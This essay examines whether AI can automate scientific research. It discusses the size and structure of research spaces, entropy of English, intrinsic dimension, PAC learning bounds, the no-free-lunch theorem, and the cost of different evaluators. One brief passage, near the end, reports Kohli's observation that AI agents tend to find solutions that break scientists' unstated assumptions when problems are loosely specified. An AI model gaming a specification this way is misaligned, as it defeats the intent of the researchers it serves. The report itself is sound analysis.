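# Can AI automate scientific research? Whether the space of research questions can be formalised and searched

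## The argument, and how research differs from recognising images or modelling text

Automating scientific research means having machines do what scientists do to find things out, from choosing what to study to deciding whether a result holds. Computer scientists have worked towards it since the 1960s. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine who taught himself to program, wanted software that could do chemistry on Mars, which is too far away for a human chemist to direct the work. The computers of the day could not do this, as Ross King and Hector Zenil recount in *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, a 2023 essay for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

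People disagree about whether machines could ever do all of a scientist's work. Some of the doubters work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. They accept that machine learning has done very well with images and language, but doubt that the same approach would work for research. They argue that the space of possible research is far larger, that someone would have to define it in advance, and that current methods could not explore it.

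### How images and text became learning tasks

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. The best-known contest on it used 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them breeds of dog. The input has a fixed format. For AlexNet, the neural network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012, it was a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one per label, which add up to one. A loss function then turns the quality of the guess into a single number:

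loss = −log p(correct label | image)

A network that gives all 1,000 labels equal probability has a loss of about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). If it gives the right label a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives that label a probability of one, the loss is zero. Training means running the network repeatedly on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time to lower the loss.

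Before training began, people picked the categories from a database of English nouns, collected the pictures and paid online workers to check them. The trained network can only choose among those categories, so it cannot output that a photograph shows something else, or that classifying dog breeds is uninteresting.

Language modelling does away with the labellers. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which the company OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 of them. The model takes in the tokens so far and gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss has the same form as before, with the token that actually came next in place of the correct label, averaged over the N tokens of a text:

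loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

Every position in a document is then a training example that includes its answer, which let OpenAI train GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020.

Language modelling is less closed than ImageNet's task in one respect. At each step the model picks a token from a fixed list, but it can add that token to its input and continue, so it can produce texts of any length. It can therefore write down any research question, hypothesis or laboratory protocol. But the loss measures how probable the model found each token given the ones before it, not whether a question is worth asking or a hypothesis is true.

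### The stages of research

Research has no such standard form, but it can be divided roughly into five stages: choosing an area, posing a question, proposing answers, designing and running tests, and judging the result. Johannes Kepler's work on Mars included all five. His area was the motion of the planets, and his question was what path would fit Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. He proposed a scheme with a circular orbit, worked out where it put the planet, and found it wrong by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He judged Brahe's observations too good to be that far out, so he gave up the circle and eventually arrived at the ellipse. Judging a result often sends researchers back to proposing answers, as it did Kepler, so the stages are better thought of as a loop than as a fixed sequence.

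In the 1970s, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed Bacon, a discovery program that they reported had rediscovered Kepler's laws. According to the OECD essay, the claim was controversial because Bacon fitted equations to data that were in effect already clean, which is very different from what Kepler did. People had already chosen the area, the question and the quantities that mattered, and Bacon proposed answers and checked them against the data.

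The template of input, output, loss and examples suits some of these stages much better than others. Predicting the shape of a protein fits it well. The input is a sequence of amino acids, the output is a set of positions for the atoms, and the loss is calculated by comparing these positions with structures measured in laboratories. Putting a task in this form is called *formalising* it, which means stating it exactly enough for a program to generate and score candidate answers. The candidates the program considers are its *hypothesis space*, which in this case is the set of possible shapes.

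It is much less clear how to do this when the task is to pose a question. The candidates would come from the *question space*, which is everything a researcher could ask, and somebody would have to decide how to score them. There is no collection of past questions with agreed labels for their worth, comparable to ImageNet's photographs with their labels for dog breeds. King and Zenil point out that science has no universally accepted criteria for the originality or relevance of a discovery, and that even awarding Nobel Prizes involves bias and subjectivity.

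### What "automate" means

A program automates one stage of research if it takes the previous stage's output and, without human help, produces something the next stage can use. To automate the whole process, a machine would have to do this for all five stages and also make the decisions that link them, such as when to repeat a test and when to drop the question.

The OECD essay offers a scale for the automation of science, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. Level Zero is science without machines. At Level One, people describe the problem in full and machines calculate. At Level Two, a machine carries out one important part of the research cycle by itself. A Level Three system can select and generate models, but human scientists still give it "the hypothesis and solution spaces". At Level Four, the machine generates and explores the hypothesis space, starting from information and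 data that people supply. Level Five needs no human input.

King and Zenil thought in 2023 that Level One was perhaps the state of the art, and that only "robot scientists" had reached Level Four. These are laboratory systems that form a hypothesis, choose an efficient experiment to test it, run the experiment with robotic equipment, revise the probabilities of the rival hypotheses and repeat the cycle. In the same essay they wrote that the best AI available could not define its own hypothesis space, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of Level Four. They probably meant that a robot scientist generates hypotheses within a description of its field that people have given it. If so, exploring a hypothesis space is a separate achievement from defining one, and the argument against automation depends on the second.

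### The argument in three premises

Let the *research space* be everything a researcher could ask, propose as an answer, or try as a test. The argument then runs:

1. The research space is vastly larger than the spaces of perception and language.
2. A machine can search only a space that someone has defined in advance.
3. Current machine learning cannot explore the research space.

Therefore AI will not automate research without new methods.

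The conclusion is about research as a whole, so someone who accepts it can also accept that machines will automate a particular stage, or every stage but one.

If automating research requires exploring the research space, the third premise implies the conclusion by itself, and the first two are best read as reasons for believing the third. One could reject both and still accept the third on other grounds, for instance that today's networks stop learning once their training ends. The second premise covers all machines, present and future. If it is true and nobody can define the research space, new methods would not help either, and the conclusion should drop its last three words. People who keep those words presumably think that someone could define the space with enough effort, or that a new kind of method would escape the restriction. The argument also depends heavily on whether "defining"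 a space means listing its members or only giving a rule that generates them.

### Who has argued this way

The parts of the argument turn up in different places, and some of the people who supply them reject the conclusion.

King and Zenil come closest to the second premise. They wrote that even the most automated systems usually receive a hypothesis to test, and that the best AI could not yet define its own hypothesis space or design its own experiments. They were describing the systems of 2023 and did not claim that machines must always have these limits.

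Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) support the third premise in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. King is one of the paper's many co-authors, so the two texts are not independent. Zenil and colleagues observed that AI had generally succeeded where there were clear performance criteria and large sets of training data. The usual approach was to pick a problem with a well-defined metric, preferably one on which earlier attempts had already made steady progress. Chess, Go, protein folding and the search for antibiotics all fitted this description. They saw no new fundamental law of nature among the results, and judged that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had by then contributed little or nothing to fundamental science. That was a fair assessment at the time, some three years before AI systems settled famous open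 problems in mathematics.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked whether there would ever be very general systems, such as "a CEO AI or a scientist AI". In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist expressed a more general doubt about current methods, replying that such systems were very unlikely with existing technologies and more than 50 years away. The neuroscientist said that image recognition and language tools were very successful in their limited domains but broke down when people pushed them "beyond the box that they're currently used in". The neuroscientist argued that nobody understands what the networks are doing, that general intelligence probably needs a body that perceives and learns at the same time, and that progress could stop at any of the many steps still to come. These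 reasons support only the third premise, because they don't depend on the size of the research space or the need to define it. The neuroscientist also admitted to disliking research that pursues capability without understanding, and to possibly being biased as a result.

Many of the other participants also expected a long wait, though most did not rule such systems out. According to *Interviews*, the summary page of Gates's project, 22% of the participants thought humanity would never develop advanced AI, most often because they did not see current progress leading to it. At some point in the conversation, 75% said it would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% were very unsure (some gave more than one answer). But the question was about general systems, and a person might expect a machine to do most office jobs without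 expecting it to choose research problems well.

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed make a claim close to the first premise. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and Javed is Sutton's former student. Their "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, is that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Sutton puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But the two see the size of the world as a reason to change the method, and they are building agents that learn continuously. They think the main technical obstacle, the tendency of networks to forget old lessons when they learn new ones, can be overcome.

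### Who expects full automation

King and Zenil expect machines to reach Level Five. Their essay reports estimates from a 2020 workshop on the Nobel Turing Challenge, a project to build AI that can do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Participants thought Level Four systems could be widespread in 10 to 15 years and Level Five systems in 20 to 30 years (2040 to 2050).

King and Zenil compare science to games such as chess. They argue that both are abstract, and that scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a machine working on one need not know about vegetables or politics. Nature also does not cheat, whereas opponents in business or war do. Game programs began as poor players and steadily improved until they beat the world champions. If ability in science also forms a continuum, from simple experiments to the work of Newton or Darwin, then machines that have made a start on it should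 keep improving. King and Zenil add that people once believed a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, and it did not. The weak point is the assumption that science forms such a continuum. The rules of chess define both the legal moves and what counts as winning, and a sceptic could say that research lacks both. King, who has spent much of his career building robot scientists, is an expert with a stake in this forecast.

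Zenil and colleagues propose that people first guide an AI system on what counts as meaningful research and then let it explore by itself, possibly in regions that human scientists could never reach. They also do not assume that machines must always have a predefined search space, and they describe two early discovery programs, Eurisko and Cyrano, as able to reconfigure their own.

Other researchers expect research to be automated as part of a wider change. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, estimated that within five or ten years expensive AI systems would do intellectual work reasonably well by human standards in some domains. Five or ten years after that, Duvenaud thought, so much computation would be running that "everything will change really quickly". Duvenaud called the estimate vague and said it might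 take ten or twenty years longer.

One can also accept the third premise and still think the conclusion matters little. In the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant describes several ways current systems might lead to much stronger ones. In one of them, the systems are not very creative, but they help human researchers find the creative methods within a couple of years. "Not without new methods" would then be true but would give little guidance about dates. The same participant is sceptical of such forecasts, and asks what justifies inferring success on much more novel tasks from success on somewhat novel ones.

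Two researchers at Google DeepMind, a company with an obvious interest in the answer, dispute the idea that a larger space must make a search fail. Pushmeet Kohli's example is AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and rewrite programs while automatic tests score them. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* credits its breakthrough to removing templates that people had provided, which gave better results by letting the system search whole algorithms instead of snippets of code. The same summary rates trustworthy evaluators, the procedures that score candidates, as at least as important as better models, and Zenil's side agrees.

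Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, gives a reason why size might matter less than it seems. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), he argues that natural things have come through long processes of selection. Evolution shaped living creatures, weathering shaped mountains, and unstable orbits did not last. What survives should therefore have a pattern, and a machine that learns the pattern can follow it to the right solution without trying everything. Hassabis makes an exception for man-made and abstract problems. Factorising large numbers, for example, may offer no pattern to learn and so nothing to guide a search.

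## How large the spaces are, and what size shows

The first premise, that the research space is vastly larger than the spaces of perception and language, is partly a claim about numbers, which counting can test. The simplest measure is a space's *nominal size*, the number of different items its format allows. An image in AlexNet's format consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each of which can take 256 values in an ordinary digital photograph. The format therefore allows 256^150,528 images, or about 10^362,500, nearly all of which look like the static on an untuned television.

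There are far fewer possible short texts than possible small pictures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,700, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Most research questions fit in 50 tokens, and there are about 10^235 strings of that length. A text would need about 77,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, to have as many possible versions as one small picture.

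Taken literally, the premise is false for written questions, because every written question is a text and so written questions cannot outnumber texts. The same is true of written hypotheses, proofs, computer programs and laboratory protocols. Removing the limit on length does not change this, because the space of texts then becomes infinite too.

### What research contains besides writing

People who find the premise plausible are probably thinking of spaces that contain more than sentences. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), Mario Krenn, a physicist who builds programs that design experiments, imagines a space of all physics experiments in which "at some random location there's a fantastic new microscope". That space contains the microscope itself, and no written description could include everything that determines whether it will work. According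 to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), earlier automated searches for better learning methods stayed within constrained, predefined spaces, whereas a system that writes its ideas in ordinary language and tests them by running code has an "unbounded action space".

Scientists have published size estimates for some of the spaces they search. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds, so a short protein of 100 links has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, a collection of proteins with the mass of the Earth would hold at most 3.3 × 10^47 of them. *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence* cites an estimate of up to 10^60 molecules that could serve as drugs. But *Molpher*, a paper on software for exploring such molecules,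 lists estimates from 10^23 to 10^100, and one calculation that puts all of chemical space at only 3.4 × 10^9. If estimates for molecules differ this much, any single figure for the space of research questions would mostly reflect how someone chose to define it.

Board games are a useful comparison because machines have mastered them. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty or hold a black or white stone, so there are 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, possible arrangements, according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics. Just over 1% of these are legal positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170 for Go and 10^47 for chess.

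| Space | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|
| Chess positions | 10^47 |
| Drug-like molecules | 10^60 (estimates vary widely) |
| Proteins of 100 amino acids | 10^130 |
| Legal Go positions | 10^170 |
| Strings of 50 tokens | 10^235 |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens | 10^4,700 |
| Images of 224 by 224 pixels | 10^362,500 |

All of these spaces are too large for any computer to search item by item. The largest belongs to image recognition, a task the doubters agree machines succeed at. So the number of items in a space does not show whether AI can do the task.

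A better version of the premise is based on the number of decisions. The German broadcaster DW says the end product of human research results from "dozens, if not hundreds, of small decisions". A hundred decisions with ten options each give 10^100 combinations, fewer than the number of possible 50-token strings. But the number grows much faster if later decisions may depend on earlier results. Suppose a researcher picks each test from ten options and every test has two possible results. A complete plan needs one test for the first step, two for the second (one for each result), four for the third, and so on. With n steps, a plan involves 2^n − 1 choices, so there are 10^(2^n − 1) possible plans. Ten steps give 10^1,023 plans, and nineteen give about 10^524,000, more than the number of possible images.

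The premise is true in this form, but it does not show that machines cannot search the space, because Go has the same structure. A complete plan for Go would include a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, and no program works out such a plan. Programs choose a move for the current position, wait for the reply and choose again. A researcher who runs nineteen tests likewise makes nineteen choices and never needs the branches for results that did not occur. Go does have the advantage that finding out who won takes almost no effort.

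Research problems can also have far more options at each step than Go and still be searchable. DeepMind (2022) turned the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, into a single-player game. In one case, the player had more than 10^33 possible moves at each step, about 30 orders of magnitude more than in Go. Its program, AlphaTensor, still found methods that needed fewer multiplications than the best ones known before, for some sizes of matrix.

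*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. One professor described automated AI research as "essentially a humongous search" through the settings that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way, given enough computing power. This is a prediction rather than a result, and it concerns settings that somebody has already identified as worth varying.

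### From nominal to effective size

The nominal size of a space can mislead, as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows on a small scale. Nine squares that can each be empty, a nought or a cross allow 3^9 = 19,683 patterns. According to *Learning to Play*, only 5,478 of these are legal positions, and only 765 remain if rotations and mirror images count as the same. A program that uses these regularities has about a twenty-fifth of the work to do and loses nothing. The *effective size* of a space is how much of it is left to search once its regularities are known.

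Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a way to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, that each letter needs under the most economical coding. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, the entropy would be log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Shannon had a reader guess unfamiliar text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader got 79 right at the first attempt. From the pattern of guesses when the reader could see the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he settled on roughly one bit.

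This small experiment used samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, but later work with quite different methods gives similar figures. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model and found 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is close to one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used no language model and found 0.77 bits per character for human prose.

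If a language has an entropy of h bits per letter, about 2^(hn) typical texts of n letters share nearly all the probability. Counting the space as a letter, there are 27^1,000, or about 10^1,431, strings of 1,000 letters, but at one bit per letter only about 2^1,000, or 10^301, are typical English. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 to 250 characters, so about 10^60 to 10^75 of the 10^235 possible fifty-token strings are typical, or somewhat more, because the opening letters of a text are harder to guess. Only some of these typical strings are questions.

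This is still far too many to list. It is also far more than people have ever written, so a question can be new and still be typical English. But the entropy of English measures how people usually write, not how valuable their sentences are, and some of the best questions may have been very improbable sentences when somebody first asked them.

A regularity helps a searcher only if the searcher knows it. In Shannon's calculations, the uncertainty about the next letter is 4.14 bits for someone who knows only how common each letter is, 3.56 bits for someone who knows which pairs of letters are common, and about 3.3 bits for someone who knows the triples. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models. For web text, the models' uncertainty was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context,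 with no sign of levelling off. One model, tracked through its training, learned short-range patterns quickly and long-range ones much more slowly. So the same collection of texts can be effectively smaller for a well-trained model than for a poorly trained one, and a space that looks unsearchable with one method may be searchable with another.

Images have a different kind of regularity. A collection of photographs might show a red ball on a white floor and differ only in the ball's size and position. Each photograph contains 150,528 numbers, but two numbers for the position and one for the size are enough to specify it, so the collection has an *intrinsic dimension* of three. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated this dimension for real datasets. Doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours on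 a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. They used this relationship to infer the dimension from the distances between images, and got between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used.

They also tested whether this number affects learning. They used a network that turns lists of random numbers into pictures to generate images of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the numbers vary. They then trained a second network to tell the breeds apart. The more numbers were free to vary, the more examples the second network needed to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the pictures while keeping the count of free numbers fixed had little or no effect, although it enormously increased the nominal size of the space of possible pictures.

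The estimates for real photographs are less certain than the results of this experiment, because the true dimension is unknown. In 43 dimensions, an image's twentieth-nearest neighbour is only about 7% further away than its nearest, so the method has to rely on small differences. Still, even an estimate ten times higher would be under 0.3% of 150,528. In theory, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension, so even 43 dimensions could require a very large number of examples.

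### Whether research has similar regularities

Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for research as a whole. Shannon could take English from a book, and Pope and colleagues had more than a million photographs. The equivalent for research would be a large sample of worthwhile questions, including ones nobody has asked.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of the internal representations that language models form of texts. It was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text, and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. A formal tone and report templates lowered the dimension, while emotion and personal detail raised it, so the figure reflects how scientists write and not what there is to discover. It doesn't show that science is simpler than fiction, and Shannon found that readers usually did somewhat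 worse at guessing scientific text than ordinary literary English.

The evidence for proteins is more direct. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?*, argue that the figure of 10^130 possible sequences for a chain of 100 amino acids is a great overestimate, because at most positions one amino acid works about as well as another. If all that matters is whether each amino acid attracts or repels water, there are only 2^100, or about 10^30, sequences. If, in addition, only about 33 amino acids on the surface matter, there are about 10^10. They estimate that life has tried between 4 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^43 sequences, and conclude that evolution may have explored practically everything useful.

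That conclusion depends on very strong simplifications. A chain that folds into the right shape may not do the right job, and the paper acknowledges that there may be many more functions than shapes. The figure of 10^10 is less secure than the general point that if many sequences do the same thing, a search needs to find only one of them. This fits Hassabis's argument that nature contains patterns a machine can learn, at least for molecules that evolution has shaped. It is much weaker evidence about research questions, which have not undergone natural selection.

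When AI systems propose research questions, the narrow range of their ideas can be a more immediate problem than the size of the space. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which several AI agents each proposed a question without seeing the others' proposals, and another agent judged them. The same few unsuccessful ideas made up 52 of 56 fresh proposals. After the system excluded those ideas, nine new proposals covered seven directions that had not come up before. The agents could therefore reach other parts of the space, but their learned preferences had kept them in a small, unproductive part of it. This is one laboratory with one set of equipment, so the proportions may not carry over to other fields.

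### How many examples a larger space requires

Learning theory gives a more exact answer to the question of what size costs. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that labels cases correctly, for instance one that predicts whether a molecule will kill a certain bacterium. It starts with a finite set of candidate rules and some labelled examples. It discards every rule that gets any example wrong and keeps one of the rules that remain. Let

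- H be the set of candidate rules (the hypothesis space), and |H| the number of rules in it;
- m be the number of labelled examples;
- ε be the largest error rate the learner will accept on new cases;
- δ be the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a rule worse than that.

Call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of all cases. It then has a chance of less than 1 − ε of getting one random example right, and less than (1 − ε)^m of getting m independent examples right. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this chance is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets every example right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). The learner wants this to be no more than δ:

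|H| × e^(−εm) ≤ δ

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives the number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For a set of 2^1,000 rules, about as many as there are typical English texts of 1,000 letters, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Multiplying their sum by 1/ε, which is 20, gives about 13,955 examples. Squaring the number of rules to 2^2,000 only about doubles the number of examples, to about 27,818. Even a set with as many rules as there are possible 224 by 224 images would need only about 17 million examples.

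The number of examples needed rises so slowly because every example tests all the rules at once. At an error rate of 5%, doubling the number of rules requires about 14 more examples. *PAC Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the same relationship in terms of bits. Picking out one of |H| rules takes log₂|H| bits, and the number of examples grows with that number rather than with |H|. Computing time is a separate limit, since no computer could check 2^1,000 rules one by one. A practical learner therefore also needs a way to find a good rule without checking them all.

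The result depends on correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source as the cases the rule will later be applied to, and on a set that contains a perfectly accurate rule. Research often lacks such labels, especially for the value of a question, where a single new label could take years of work.

The assumption of independence also fails. Papers build on one another, journals prefer positive results, and a question worth asking in 1900 may have been answered since. A rule that fits past questions may therefore do badly on future ones. But scientists also depart from random sampling on purpose. They choose each experiment based on the results of the last one, and a well-chosen experiment can rule out far more hypotheses than a random example would.

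If no rule in the set is perfectly accurate, the learner may discard all of them. The lecture notes also give a version of the bound that doesn't assume a perfect rule. For 2^1,000 rules and the same ε and δ, it requires about 140,000 examples and guarantees only that each rule's error rate on the examples is within five percentage points of its true error rate. The learner can then pick a rule close to the best in the set, but that rule may be poor, and more data will not add a better one to the set.

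Even when all the assumptions hold, a low average error may be the wrong goal. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that research ideas have a long tail, with many mediocre ones and a few of great importance, and that machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. Suppose one question in a hundred is excellent. A rule that labels every question mediocre is then wrong only 1% of the time, which meets the 5% target, but it never finds an excellent question. Lowering the error target ε to 0.001 excludes that rule, but with 2^1,000 rules it raises the number of labelled questions needed to about 698,000.

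## How feedback limits or guides a search

A learner can handle an enormous set of rules because each labelled example is evidence against many wrong rules at once. In many other searches, each trial reveals much less. How much a trial reveals can matter far more than the number of candidates.

A lock with 40 switches, each either up or down, has 2^40 settings, or about 1.1 × 10^12, and only one opens it. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, nobody can do better than to try settings without repeating any. This takes about 5.5 × 10^11 attempts on average.

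If the lock also had a display showing how many switches were in the right position, a searcher could flip one switch at a time, leaving it there if the number went up and flipping it back if the number went down. One pass along the row would open the lock in about 40 attempts, although the number of possible settings would be the same. At one attempt a day, opening the lock would take about six weeks with the display and about 1.5 billion years without it.

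In Shannon's terms, finding the setting takes 40 bits of information. The display supplies one bit per flip. The first attempt on the plain lock supplies about 4 × 10^−11 of a bit on average, because the searcher can already be almost certain it will fail.

Random errors in the feedback do much less harm than having so little feedback. Suppose the display goes the wrong way one time in ten. Testing each switch eleven times and taking the majority result requires 440 attempts and gives about a 99% chance of getting all 40 right. A consistent error is worse because repeating the test doesn't correct it. If the display always counts the wrong position of one switch as right, the searcher ends up with a setting that scores 40 out of 40 but doesn't open the lock. The searcher will notice that the lock is still shut, but in research such an error can go unnoticed for years.

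Proteins seem to get something like feedback as they fold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein has about 10^300 possible shapes. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. Hassabis infers that the differences in energy between shapes must guide the chain.

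### The no-free-lunch theorem

Flipping one switch at a time works well on the lock with the display and is useless on the plain one. One might hope for a method that does well on every problem, but Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any advantage a method has on some problems is offset by its performance on others. To state their theorem exactly, let

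- X be a finite set of candidates, and Y a finite set of possible scores;
- f be a function that gives every candidate in X a score from Y, so that each f is one possible problem;
- a₁ and a₂ be two search methods, which choose each new candidate using only the candidates and scores seen so far, and never try the same one twice;
- d be a list of m scores, in the order in which a method might see them.

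Then, for any a₁, a₂, m and d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over all possible functions f from X to Y. If a method involves no chance, it either sees the list d on a given problem or does not, so each probability is 1 or 0. The equation then means that both methods see any given list of scores on exactly the same number of problems. Their average performance is therefore equal under any measure that depends only on the scores seen, such as the best score after m trials.

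An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. One method tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each method produces each of the four possible score sequences (0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1) on two of the eight problems. Using A's score to choose the next candidate doesn't help, because across all eight problems that score carries no information about B or C.

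Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that, by the theorem, a method that always moves towards worse scores and one that moves towards better scores each beat the other on the same number of problems.

The theorem averages over every possible function, and hardly any of these resemble a real problem, so it does not prove that a general searcher for research is impossible. If each setting of the 40 switches scores 0 or 1, there are 2^(2^40) functions. A typical one is a table of random digits, and specifying it would take a file of about 137 gigabytes. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reviews the objection that the set contains many "unnatural" functions which would never arise in practice. If real problems were like these functions, human scientists would fail too, because no observation would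 help them predict the next.

A later version of the theorem gives the exact conditions under which it holds. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods have the same average performance on a finite set of functions if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which candidate gets which score, for any function in the set, always gives a function that is also in the set.

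Plain locks meet this condition because shuffling the scores of one gives another plain lock that opens at a different setting, so no method can improve on 5.5 × 10^11 attempts. Locks with a display don't meet it, since shuffling their scores would put a 39 next to a 3, which never happens in such a lock. One method can therefore be more than ten billion times faster than blind guessing on these locks. Igel and Toussaint also report that only a negligible share of all sets of functions are closed under permutation, and that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be.

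The theorem shows that a searcher needs an *inductive bias*, meaning built-in or learned preferences that make it try some candidates before others. Flipping one switch at a time, for example, is a good method only if each switch affects the score separately. The theorem does not show which bias is right. Wolpert's 2020 paper notes that people have no formal justification for expecting their favourite method to do well if they simply assume that it suits their problems. For both people and machines, the reasons to expect a method to do well have to come from knowledge of the problems or experience with similar ones.

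A good bias can also substitute for feedback. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Kohli said that FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also had a language model write programs, tested a great many candidates for each discovery. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer. Kohli attributes such gains to the newer language models' better understanding of code, which makes more of their proposals sensible attempts at the task.

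The theorem also assumes a "black-box" method, which receives only a score for each candidate. Researchers often get more information than that. A chemist whose reaction fails can analyse what formed instead, and the result may suggest what to change.

### Five evaluators compared

Outside puzzles, somebody has to pay for the feedback and wait for it, and it can be wrong. The main evaluators in research differ greatly in these respects. (A wet-lab assay is a laboratory test on real chemicals, cells or tissue.)

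| Evaluator | Cost of one test | Delay | Noise | Agreement with the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very low | Seconds to minutes | None | Complete, if the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Simulation | Low to high | Seconds to weeks | Usually small | As good as the model behind it |
| Wet-lab assay | Moderate to high | Days to months | Considerable, but repeats reduce it | Good for the property measured, weaker for its effect in a patient |
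| Clinical trial | Very high | Years | Large, because patients differ | Close, for the patients and outcomes studied |
| Verdict of a field decades later | Spread over many careers | Decades | Large, because fashion and luck play a part | Closest, though whole fields also make mistakes |

The evaluators that come closest to the real goal tend to be slow and expensive. Proof checking is an exception, because a correct formal proof is usually what the mathematician wanted. Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a proof, which a checker can test against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test by building the protein and trying it in a living system. This is one reason so many of AI's recent successes have been in mathematics.

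Even a perfect checker tests only what people have written down. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, reports that scientists working with AI agents have to specify their problems extremely precisely, because otherwise the agents tend to find solutions that break the scientists' unstated assumptions.

Simulations are useful mainly for narrowing down which candidates to test. DeepMind's GNoME, a neural network that predicts the stability of crystals, proposed 2.2 million new materials and rated 380,000 of them as stable. Kohli says laboratories must still make and test the promising ones, so his comparison of the result to 800 years of scientific progress is generous.

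How many laboratory tests a filter saves depends on how often it passes a bad candidate. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and a simulation passes 90% of those that work and 1% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 candidates it passes 90 good ones and 999 bad ones, so a laboratory needs about 12 tests per success, compared with 1,000 without a filter. If the simulation passes 10% of the bad ones, the laboratory needs about 112 tests per success. These figures assume that the simulation's errors are random, but a program that searches for the highest simulated score will tend to find candidates whose scores are too high.

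Drug developers test a molecule first in a wet-lab assay and then in clinical trials. Kohli says it used to take up to two years to find a molecule that binds to a chosen protein, and that AI has cut this to between a few weeks and a few months. The molecule then has to go through three phases of clinical trials, which take as long as before. The slowest feedback in the table is for continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists accepted only in the 1960s. A search that had to wait that long for feedback could test only one or two ideas in a researcher's working life.

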